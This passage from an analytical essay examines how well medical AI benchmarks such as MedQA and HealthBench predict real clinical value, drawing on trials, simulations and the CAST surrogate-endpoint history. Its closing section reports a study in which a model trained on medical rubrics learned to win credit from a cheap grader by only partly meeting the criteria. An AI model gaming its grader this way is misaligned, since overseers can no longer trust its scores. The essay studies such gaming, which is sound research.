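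Their main examples are SuperGLUE, its predecessor GLUE and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. GLUE's designers had a fairly definite question, whether a system could carry its knowledge of English from one task to another. But GLUE's tasks also require knowledge about the world, so one score mixes the two. Others used the scores to support much larger claims. In 2018, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, cited progress on ImageNet and GLUE to support the view that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon.

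Raji and colleagues contrast these tests with more practical ones such as machine translation, where researchers can ask whether the benchmark reflects the job users want done. They conclude that a general benchmark can't exist. They are probably right about a test of everything, but a small sample can sometimes support a broad conclusion. Pollsters can estimate a country's views by questioning a thousand people because they know roughly which population they are sampling. Nobody has a comparable list of all the reading people do, and SQuAD's passages came only from prominent Wikipedia articles.

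### Gains between generations of models

The best reply to these critics is that the scores did track real improvements. Miller and colleagues' new tests support this for reading, since systems that did better on SQuAD also did better on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews, which their developers had not been competing on. A company choosing between BiDAF and XLNet in 2019 would have been right to trust the SQuAD ranking for most ordinary text.

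In the same tests, XLNet matched the practised researchers on the original questions but fell well behind them on questions about Amazon reviews, which is evidence against the claim that machines had overtaken people.

In medicine, MedQA scores rose from 36.7% in 2020 to 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2 in 2023. If a system guesses blindly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, these scores correspond to knowing about 16% and 82% of the answers. Shortcuts and practice with the format probably account for part of the rise. Leaked questions could explain all of it only if Med-PaLM 2 had memorised nearly four fifths of the test, but Google's search of the training data found very little overlap.

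Two other results suggest that much of the gain came from medical knowledge. GPT-4 had no special medical training, yet it scored about 30 points higher than the best biomedical model of December 2022, so developers can't have produced the whole rise by training models specifically for medical exams. When Bedi and colleagues removed the right answers from MedQA questions, the stronger models stayed ahead of the weaker ones, and DeepSeek-R1's lead over Llama 3.3 grew from 12 points to 41.

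Raji and Mitchell could accept all this, since a test can track growing knowledge without showing that a model is ready to practise medicine. Flan-PaLM, for example, already had a passing score on MedQA when clinicians found much wrong with its longer answers.

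## Whether medical scores predict results with patients

The rise in MedQA scores probably reflects a real gain in medical knowledge, but a hospital that buys an AI system wants healthier patients. The score is useful to the hospital only if systems that score higher lead to better care. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with drugs, because what they can measure quickly is often not what patients care about.

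### Extra heartbeats and the CAST trial

Trials that measure outcomes such as survival can take years. To save time, researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a laboratory value, in place of the outcome.

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they reduced deaths. Each patient first tried the drugs, and the main comparison included only patients whose extra beats had largely gone away. Of these, 755 then took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo.

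The drugs had done well on the surrogate measure, suppressing extra heartbeats, because the researchers had excluded patients whose extra beats persisted. But the drugs could also cause a fatal heart rhythm, especially in a damaged heart. Extra beats predicted fairly well which patients would die, as long as no one was trying to suppress them.

In 1989, the year CAST's first results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice set out two requirements for a surrogate. It must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. The second requirement means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient took should not improve our prediction of survival. Extra beats predicted survival but did not capture the drugs' whole effect on it.

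Few surrogates meet the second requirement exactly, so researchers now usually compare how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome in many trials. If treatments that change the surrogate more also tend to change the outcome more, the surrogate is a reasonable guide to the next treatment of a similar kind. Blood pressure does well by this standard, because drugs that lower it in different ways have also prevented strokes.

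For MedQA, the treatment is whatever a developer does to raise the score, and the outcome is what happens to patients. A correlation between scores and results across existing models would meet only the first requirement. To check the second, researchers would need to measure patients' results each time developers raised the score in a different way, such as with more clinical text or more practice questions. Studies so far mostly address the first requirement, and most don't measure patients' health.

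### Exam questions matched to hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested whether MedQA scores predict how well models make decisions about real patients. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which a doctor had written the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". For the invented thyroid question in the first section, they would have looked for ten patients whose doctors had planned to give levothyroxine. The models were given answer options only for the exam questions.

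They reported results for seven models, in per cent. The last column follows from the other three if every question has the same number of matching cases:

| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Cases matching a question it got right | Cases matching a question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | about 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | about 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | about 18 |
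| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | about 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | about 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | about 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | about 11 |

Alaa and colleagues compared the third and fourth columns. They found little improvement and concluded that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict success on similar real cases. The last two columns suggest a more favourable reading for Biomerge, which was right about 49% of the time on cases that matched its correct exam answers and about 19% of the time on the others. Its exam answers were therefore a fairly good guide to which real cases it could handle, while GPT-4's were almost no guide. Some of the gap between 49% and 19% may arise because common conditions are easier both in exams and in real cases.

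The exam was worse at ranking the models, which is buyers' main use for it. Llama 3 came sixth of the seven on MedQA and first on the real cases. The correlation between the two scores across all seven models is about −0.06, but with so few models, the true relationship could still be quite strong in either direction. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score but may have little to do with its medical knowledge.

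The doctor's decision is an imperfect answer key too. A note might support two reasonable drugs, and a model that named the one the doctor didn't prescribe would presumably get no credit.

Alaa and colleagues also compared the exam's content with that of the records. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Real notes mentioned far more medical concepts than the exam's vignettes, which include only what the reader needs. Doctors have to decide which facts to ignore, and MedQA barely tests that skill.

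### Finding the facts before the diagnosis

Exam vignettes also supply the facts, so the reader doesn't have to collect them. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters, using 2,400 cases they built from the records of patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

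In the easier version, the model received all the relevant information at once. On a sample of 80 patients, four hospital doctors were right about 89% of the time on average, and the five models were 16 to 25 points lower. In the harder version, the model started with the patient's account of the illness and had to ask for examinations, blood tests and scans. Three models took both versions on the full set:

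| Model | All information supplied | Model has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 67.8 | 54.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 |

Each model lost between 11 and 13 points. The models often reached a diagnosis without ordering the tests that guidelines call for. WizardLM asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases. Asking for the "main diagnosis" or "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" could change accuracy for a single disease by up to about ten points.

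These models were all based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, because the rules on the hospital data prohibited sending it to OpenAI or Google. Llama 2 Chat correctly recognised only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, even when given the normal range. That result is a poor guide to any later model, but the experiment's design is still useful because it tests medical knowledge separately from the ability to decide what to ask.

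*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turns MedQA questions into simulated consultations. One language model plays the doctor, and others play the patient, report test results and judge the diagnosis. The doctor has 20 turns to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. There are 214 such cases, according to *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, which reuses them.

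Of 11 models tested in the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 62.1%, GPT-4 scored 51.6% and Llama 3 70B scored 19%. MedQA accuracy only weakly predicted these results. With ten turns instead of 20, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, most likely because it had too few turns to gather the information it needed. But some of the gap between MedQA and simulation scores must come from removing the answer options, and scores also depended on how the simulation was set up. Changing the model that played the patient moved GPT-4's score by up to six points. Letting models keep a notebook from one case to the next improved Llama 3's accuracy by as much as 92% in relative terms, though its medical training was the same. Three human doctors averaged 54%, but their scores varied too widely (±28.5 points) for the comparison with the models to mean much.

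*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. At each stage of a case, a model had to list the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, name the final diagnosis or plan treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where failure rates were often above 80%.

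That figure sounds worse than it is, because an answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time. Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off. They tested no doctors, so nobody knows how often a doctor would pass by the same rule.

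They propose a new score, the area of a five-sided chart with one corner for each kind of question, and say that it separates the models better than plain accuracy. Most of the extra separation probably arises because a shape's area grows with the square of its width. Accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become areas of about 0.66 and 0.81, even if each model does equally well on every kind of question. The two scores ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

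Gong and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They found that leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style tests and 45–69% on tests meant to resemble practice. They present the difference as a measure of how far exam results fail to carry over to practice, but it can't really be one, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. A test designer can produce a score of 45% by choosing hard cases.

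Newer models can do very well when someone else has already gathered the facts. Peter Brodeur and colleagues released a study as a preprint in 2024, with "superhuman performance" in the title, and published it in *Science* in 2026. They tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. On five cases about how to treat a patient, its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual reference sources. They also tested an o1 model on the records of fewer than 80 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Using the information available at arrival, it gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it about two thirds of the time, compared with about half the time for two experienced doctors.

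This is strong evidence against the view that models succeed only by eliminating answer options. The emergency records were also messy, unlike exam vignettes. But the hospital's staff had already talked to the patients, examined them and decided what to write down. The experiment compared what the model and the doctors could infer from those notes, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

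### Members of the public with a chatbot

People who consult a chatbot at home have no staff to write the notes. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment to see how well this works. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers described in the first section.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider. The scenarios were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

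The team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the website of the National Health Service. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. They answered two questions:

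1. Which service do you need? The five choices ran from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance.
2. Which medical conditions did you consider? An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The results, in per cent, were:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
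| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the models | Below 34.5 | Below 44.2 |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a service and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of its answers were correct.

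The transcripts show two places where information got lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their rate when given the whole scenario. People then often failed to use the correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

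The models made errors too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 95% to 34%, which attracts the most attention, isn't quite a fair comparison, because a longer list has more chances to include a relevant condition. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked to name every relevant condition may well list more. The question about services doesn't have this problem, because everyone picked one of five choices. The gap there was about 12 points, which is still a serious loss on the decision that matters most to a sick person.

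Bean and colleagues then checked whether existing tests would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. Across scenarios, MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with real users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

They also replaced the participants with language models instructed to act as patients without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did. This matters for AgentClinic, which also uses simulated patients.

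The participants were healthy people imagining symptoms described to them. A frightened patient might behave differently, and would know things about their own body that a scenario leaves out. Even so, the experiment is much closer than an exam to how people really use chatbots, and its control group shows how people would have done without a chatbot.

### Dividing up the 61 points

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, tried to work out how much of the fall from 95% to 34% a better benchmark could have revealed. They changed one condition at a time:

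| Who describes the problem | Format | Who gives the final answer | Correct | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | One message | Model | 95 | |
| Member of the public | One message | Model | 83 | 12 |
| Member of the public | Conversation | Model | 64 | 19 |
| Member of the public | Conversation | Member of the public | 34 | 30 |

They call the first two changes task assumptions, because researchers can test them by collecting conversations. A benchmark could include messages written by patients and allow several turns. The last change is an outcome assumption. It depends on what people do with the advice, which researchers can find out only by watching people decide. On this account, better benchmarks could have revealed 31 of the 61 points, and the other 30 required an experiment with people.

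How the drop in accuracy is divided depends on the order of the steps, because the problems affect one another. Suppose a conversation does little harm when a doctor describes the case, since the first message already contains everything the model needs. If accuracy in that condition were 90%, switching to a conversation first would lower accuracy by only 5 points, and switching from doctor to patient would then lower it by another 26, to 64%. Patients' wording would then seem a much bigger problem than conversation, even though the data were the same.

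Raman and colleagues acknowledge this but say that the total for the two task assumptions stays the same in any order. That is true only if the user's decision comes last. If people first read the model's replies to complete descriptions written by doctors, and 75% of them then named a relevant condition, the user's decision would account for 20 points and the two task assumptions together would account for 41. The claim that better benchmarks could close about half the gap therefore also depends on the order.

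They offer the numbers as a rough guide to what to test first, and the split seems useful for that. Developers could also use it to decide what to fix. A chatbot might recover some of the first 31 points by asking about missing symptoms. It might recover some of the other 30 by ending with a single clear recommendation, though a benchmark couldn't measure that improvement.

### Trials in clinics

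The evidence is mixed on whether doctors benefit more from LLMs than the public does, even though doctors can describe a case properly and judge the advice they get. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with an LLM did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone. Another study they cite found a similar pattern among radiologists reading chest X-rays.

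The largest favourable result comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but may ignore its advice.

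Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and a panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Over the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported effects imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. The safety reports included no case where the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

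The benefit depended a good deal on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians often ignored the red warnings, and the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4%, which could easily have been due to chance. Managers then explained the tool, coached individuals and showed each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

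GPT-4o was also one of the models in the chatbot experiment, where it didn't help. Its knowledge of medicine was presumably much the same in both cases. At Penda, a trained person wrote down the symptoms, and the tool interrupted when it found a problem. MedQA tests the model alone, so the score would be the same for both uses.

OpenAI funded the Penda study and took part in the analysis. The study's main weakness is how it measured errors. The raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller records. Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%, but some of that drop may reflect better notes rather than better conversations with patients. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

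Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance. With a margin of about 0.6 points either way, the data fit anything from no effect to a reduction of about a quarter. The study couldn't have settled whether the tool improves patients' health, because about 61% of patients didn't answer the call and most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway. Fewer errors in the record should mean healthier patients, and this link seems much more plausible than one between MedQA scores and health. But errors in the record are still a surrogate for patients' health, and this study doesn't validate them as one.

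In a less favourable trial, Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM that advised health workers, using laboratory tests and on-site doctors as a check. According to Raman and colleagues, the health workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses after seeing the advice, and the notes written with the LLM's help made a better impression. But the health workers became no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them. If the researchers had relied on opinions of the notes, they would have reported a success.

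The two trials differed in their tools, staff and measurements, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Researchers could check whether Penda's gain reflected better care or better notes by repeating the study with laboratory tests or independent examinations for a random sample of patients.

### BenchmarkCards

Raman and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish a short form with every test, which they call a BenchmarkCard. The designer states how the test works. Anyone thinking of using a system then checks each answer against their own situation. A card for MedQA, and the notes of a hospital planning a chatbot for patients, might look like this:

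| Question | MedQA | The hospital's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the cases? | Exam boards | Patients, in their own words |
| Is all the necessary information there? | Almost always | Often not |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What does the score count? | Correct options | The hospital wants patients to get the right care |

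The first three rows are task assumptions and the last two are outcome assumptions. All five differ here, so the hospital should put little weight on the MedQA score. MedQA would be a much closer match for a company building a revision aid for medical students.

A careful reader could get everything on the card from the paper that introduced the test. Raman and colleagues reply that people from many backgrounds now use the same models and can't be expected to know the same things. This is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested whether the cards change anyone's decisions. A vendor with a perfect MedQA score has no obvious reason to draw attention to the card, though the team suggests conferences could require one with every new benchmark.

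### Staged evaluation

After reading the card, the hospital would test the assumptions that don't hold, starting with the cheapest. Raman and colleagues call this staged evaluation:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect real messages and conversations.
3. Measure how much the model's performance drops on them, and improve the model if the drop is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they could matter and how little is already known about them.
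5. Test the most important ones in experiments with users or in randomised trials.

This order resembles drug development, in which small early studies stop many bad candidates before an expensive trial. Following it would have saved effort in the chatbot experiment, because the models already did much worse at step 3.

The number of samples needed for step 3 depends on the size of the drop, although the team says that only a few are needed. A hospital would need about 100 cases of each kind to reliably detect a fall from 95% to 83%, and nearly 700 of each to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. That five-point fall may well matter when the advice concerns chest pain.

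They also say that the system is safe to use once the remaining drop is small enough. This doesn't follow, because a small drop means only that the benchmark accurately forecasts real performance, which may be poor. If a model chooses the right service 56% of the time both on the benchmark and with patients, the drop is zero and the advice is still often wrong. The hospital also has to know how patients would do without the system. Researchers discovered the harm in CAST because half the patients took a placebo.

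### Trials of models that have been replaced

The most practical objection to trials is that AI companies replace their models too quickly for trial results to stay current. Bean and colleagues published their results in February 2026, but people had used the models in the autumn of 2024. A company can always answer that its new model is better, and Bowman's warning about citing old failures partly supports that answer.

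Running the experiment accounted for little of that delay. Bean and colleagues collected all their data in under eight weeks, and the paper appeared about 16 months later. Penda's main study period lasted seven weeks, and its results came out three months after it ended. Researchers could shorten the wait considerably by releasing results before peer review. Trials of long-term outcomes, such as whether a tool prevents strokes, would still be slow because those outcomes take a long time to appear.

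Some findings also remain relevant after the model is replaced. People will probably go on leaving out symptoms when they type to a chatbot, and busy clinicians will go on ignoring warnings until they have a reason to heed them. A new model might work better despite both problems, but its developer should have to show that it does. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores would narrow or widen the gap they found.

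Penda could keep up with new models without running a trial for each one. Its tool, AI Consult, sends instructions to a general-purpose model, so the clinics can swap in a new model without rebuilding the tool. For clinicians in the control group, AI Consult ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have given. Penda could run each new model silently beside the old one and have doctors compare the warnings. If they were nearly the same, the earlier trial would remain a fair guide to the new model's effects. If the new model gave twice as many red warnings, clinicians might start ignoring them, and Penda would need to run another randomised trial.

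Trials of models that have since been replaced would also help answer the question CAST raised about surrogates. Each trial links a model's benchmark score to its effect on patients. After a dozen trials of successive models in similar clinics, researchers could check whether higher scores went with better health, as lower blood pressure went with fewer strokes. Raman and colleagues propose a public database of LLM trials, which would make that comparison much easier.

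## Replacement benchmarks and how they are optimised in turn

Trials with patients are slow and expensive, so researchers usually respond to a weak benchmark by building a better one. A new benchmark can remove a known fault, such as answer options that help a system guess. But it also gives developers a new score to raise, and they may find a shortcut to raising that one too.

### SQuAD 2.0

Every question in the first SQuAD had an answer in its passage, so a system could always pick the most likely-looking phrase. In June 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the passage doesn't answer. Crowdworkers made these questions resemble the answerable ones and checked that the passage contained a plausible wrong answer. For the invented lighthouse passage, a worker might ask "What did the keeper's son hang on the reef?" The passage mentions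 only a daughter, so a system should give no answer, and one that replies "an oil lantern" scores 0. The misleading detail is in the question rather than in the passage, where Jia and Liang had put it in their earlier work.

A system that scored about 86 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 scored only 66 on SQuAD 2.0. Even that score is weaker than it looks, because about half the test questions have no answer, and a program that never answers scores about 49.

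According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*, the best F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 66.3 in May 2018 to 89.47 in March 2019, just above the human figure. Systems took 10 months to pass that figure, compared with 25 on version 1.1. The comparison makes the new test look easier than it was, because BERT came out halfway through those 10 months and helped on both versions. Systems passed the human figure on version 1.1 in September 2018, so the extra difficulty of version 2.0 delayed them by about six months. By 2020 the best F1 on version 2.0 was 93.01.

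These systems had learned to decline to answer, which is safer than always guessing, but the skill didn't carry over well. In 2021 Elior Sulem, Jamaal Hay and Dan Roth tested models trained on SQuAD 2.0 with simple questions about events in other texts. The models often failed to identify unanswerable questions, even when the passage contained nothing of the right type, as when a "who" question was paired with a passage that named no one. They had probably learned the patterns that SQuAD's crowdworkers tended to follow when writing unanswerable questions.

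### Questions written to beat a model

SQuAD 2.0's workers had to guess what would fool a system. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Max Bartolo and colleagues had workers test their questions against a model as they wrote them. A worker read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model immediately answered the same question. If the model was right, the worker tried again. The team did this with three models in turn, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (a stronger successor to BERT), and collected 12,000 questions against each.

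Keeping only the questions that a model fails removes many shortcuts, because a question the model can answer by matching words never gets into the test. It also keeps the test hard for the best model of the day. RoBERTa, after ordinary training on SQuAD, failed the questions that workers had written to defeat it. Training it on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised its F1 on those questions to 39.9. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself gave 41.0, which is hardly any better. The weaknesses that workers found in an old model were still useful for improving a new one.

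It is less clear whether training on such questions makes a model read better in general. In 2021 Divyansh Kaushik, who had earlier tested models without the passage, ran a large experiment with three colleagues. They randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to beat, then trained models on each set. Models trained on the model-beating questions usually did better on other questions of that kind but worse on a range of ordinary datasets. Bartolo's team had found that models trained on such questions did well on ordinary ones, though less well as the model that workers had to beat got stronger. Kaushik's result is more convincing because his team assigned workers at random.

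Both findings suggest that people who try to beat a model tend to write unusual questions. A test made this way shows where one model fails, but its mix of questions depends on that model. Bowman's objection to tests built from a model's errors therefore applies to it too.

### Contrast sets

In 2020, Matt Gardner and a large group of colleagues proposed a repair that takes less work. Experts take existing test items and make small changes that usually alter the right answer. Each group of related items is called a contrast set. For the lighthouse passage, the answer to "Was the light working in 1912?" is no, because the repairs began in 1911 and took two years. Changing 1912 to 1914 makes the answer yes. A system that relies on the general look of the question will give the same answer to both.

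"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets, several of them reading tests. Models scored as much as 25% lower on these sets than on the original tests. The paper also reports how often a model got every item in a set right, which is a stricter measure because a single mistake fails the whole set.

One advantage of contrast sets over model-beating questions is that experts don't choose the changes based on what a particular model gets wrong. But they have to write each change by hand, and they cover only the differences they think of. A low score is good evidence that a model is using a shortcut, but a high score is weaker evidence of reading comprehension, since developers can train on altered questions once they know what the alterations look like. Jia and Liang's retrained model similarly learned to ignore the last sentence.

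### Defining comprehension first

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020), Jesse Dunietz and colleagues thought these repairs should have started with a definition of comprehension. They complained that test designers look for questions that seem difficult and seldom ask what a system should understand from the text. For short stories, they proposed that a reader should know where things are, when events happen, how one event leads to another and why the characters act as they do.

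The lighthouse passage shows how this differs from SQuAD. If asked why the keeper's daughter rowed out every evening, nearly every reader will say that she wanted to warn ships off the reef, but the passage doesn't contain that reason. SQuAD can't include this question because each answer has to be a stretch of words from the passage. A designer who began with the definition would have included the question.

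Dunietz and colleagues used their definition to write questions about existing test stories, and a leading model of the time did badly on them. That result is now six years old and is weak evidence about current systems. Their argument is still useful because designers can use it to work out which questions are missing. However, the definition covers only stories, and a manual or a contract would need its own. Questions like the one about the daughter also call for answers in the reader's own words, which somebody has to mark.

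### The Kenyan competition

The easiest way to mark free text is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. A 2025 competition in Kenya used one such measure, ROUGE, to score programs that read a nurse's account of a case and wrote the response a clinician might give. The competition had 439 active participants and a $10,000 prize.

Three days before the competition closed, one competitor, Koleshjr (2025), posted a warning on its forum titled *Dear Clinician AI Builders*. Koleshjr reported taking the text of each case, deleting the references to the nurse, tidying the punctuation and submitting the result as the answer. This scored 0.3983, which Koleshjr said was close to the scores of careful answers from advanced LLMs, even though it contained no medical advice beyond what was in the question. Koleshjr also reported that cutting an LLM's response off after 64 tokens (word fragments)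 scored better than letting it run to 256, when it was nearly complete.

These figures come from one entrant's forum post, though another entrant reported the same score of 40 from pasting in the prompt. A third pointed out that the organisers planned a second round of evaluation, so the word count may not have decided the prize, but it did determine what people worked on. According to Koleshjr, nearly all of the top 50 entries used T5, an older model good at summarising, and didn't answer the clinical question.

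Koleshjr suggested using a strong LLM as the judge. OpenAI had released a benchmark that does this the month before.

### How HealthBench produces a score

HealthBench came out in May 2025. It works in five steps:

1. OpenAI assembled 5,000 health conversations, most of them between an AI system and a simulated user. Each one ends with a message from the user.
2. More than 250 doctors wrote criteria for a good reply, about 49,000 in all. A criterion carries up to 10 points if it describes something desirable, or up to minus 10 if it describes something bad.
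3. The model being tested writes the next reply.
4. Another model, originally GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion.
5. A program adds up the points and divides by the total of the positive ones. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a real item. The user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone, doesn't think it is an emergency and wants to improve their posture. One criterion gives 9 points for advice on relieving the strain and improving posture. Another gives 6 points for suggesting less texting and more calls. A third takes away 5 points if the reply fails to recommend professional help should symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. If these were the only criteria, the maximum would be 15 points, and replies would score as follows:

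| What the reply contains | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Posture advice only | 9 − 5 = 4 | 27% |
| Posture advice and the tip about calls | 9 + 6 − 5 = 10 | 67% |
| Posture advice and when to seek help | 9 | 60% |
| All three | 15 | 100% |
| None of them | −5 | −33% |

This is a large improvement on counting words or choosing from four options. A reply can earn credit for being partly right, and doctors chose the criteria. But the second reply scores higher than the third, even though the third includes a warning about when a sore neck might be serious. The program adds all the points together, so points for a minor tip can make up for a missing warning.

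The doctors also couldn't anticipate every bad reply. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which introduces a rival set of tests, argues that HealthBench's criteria favour exhaustive and cautious answers and that the benchmark doesn't cover the back-and-forth a doctor would want from an assistant.

### Scores since 2025

When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 led with 60%, and GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI also published HealthBench Hard, a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, on which o3 scored 32% and GPT-4o scored 0. GPT-5 reached 46% on the harder subset in August 2025. In a February 2026 podcast, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, put the company's best models at around 40% and competitors' at around 20%, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Karan Singhal* (2026).

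The highest of these scores now comes from a fairly small model. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that NAVER, a South Korean internet company, built for hospitals that can't send patient data outside. The model scored 51.5% on HealthBench Hard, more than any other model in the comparison, including proprietary ones. Google's Gemma 4, the model NAVER started from, scored 23.8%. But NAVER didn't adjust these scores for length, so they don't show how KMed would rank if longer answers lost points.

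NAVER reached that result partly by training KMed on rubrics, the lists of criteria used for marking. Its team generated thousands of simulated consultations, had another model write weighted criteria for 10,000 of them, and rewarded KMed for meeting those criteria. The team didn't use HealthBench's own questions for this, but it did train on the test task, in the sense used in the earlier section on reused tests.

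Some of the 28-point gain may well be real, because the example answers taught the model to ask about missing information and to check whether the user's request rests on a mistake, and real users do leave out symptoms. KMed also improved by 17 points on a separate set of professional questions, and its scores on four multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. NAVER's report cites another team's work, ConRub-Med, in which rubric training raised a model's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.5% to 33.2% but lowered its score on MedXpertQA from 22.4% to 17.6%. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the work on rubrics displaced other useful skills in ConRub-Med but apparently not in KMed.

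### Training on rubrics

Like NAVER's team, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on HealthBench's own conversations, using 4,000 for training and the other 1,000 for testing. This is open and legitimate research, but a model trained this way can learn what HealthBench's doctors usually give points for, as well as how to answer health questions.

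Two experiments tested whether the answers actually get better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical rubrics, with a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, grading each answer against the criteria. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of these new credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. Qwen had learned to get credit from GPT-4o-mini, often by supplying only one of two things a criterion required or by mentioning the right topic without making the required point.

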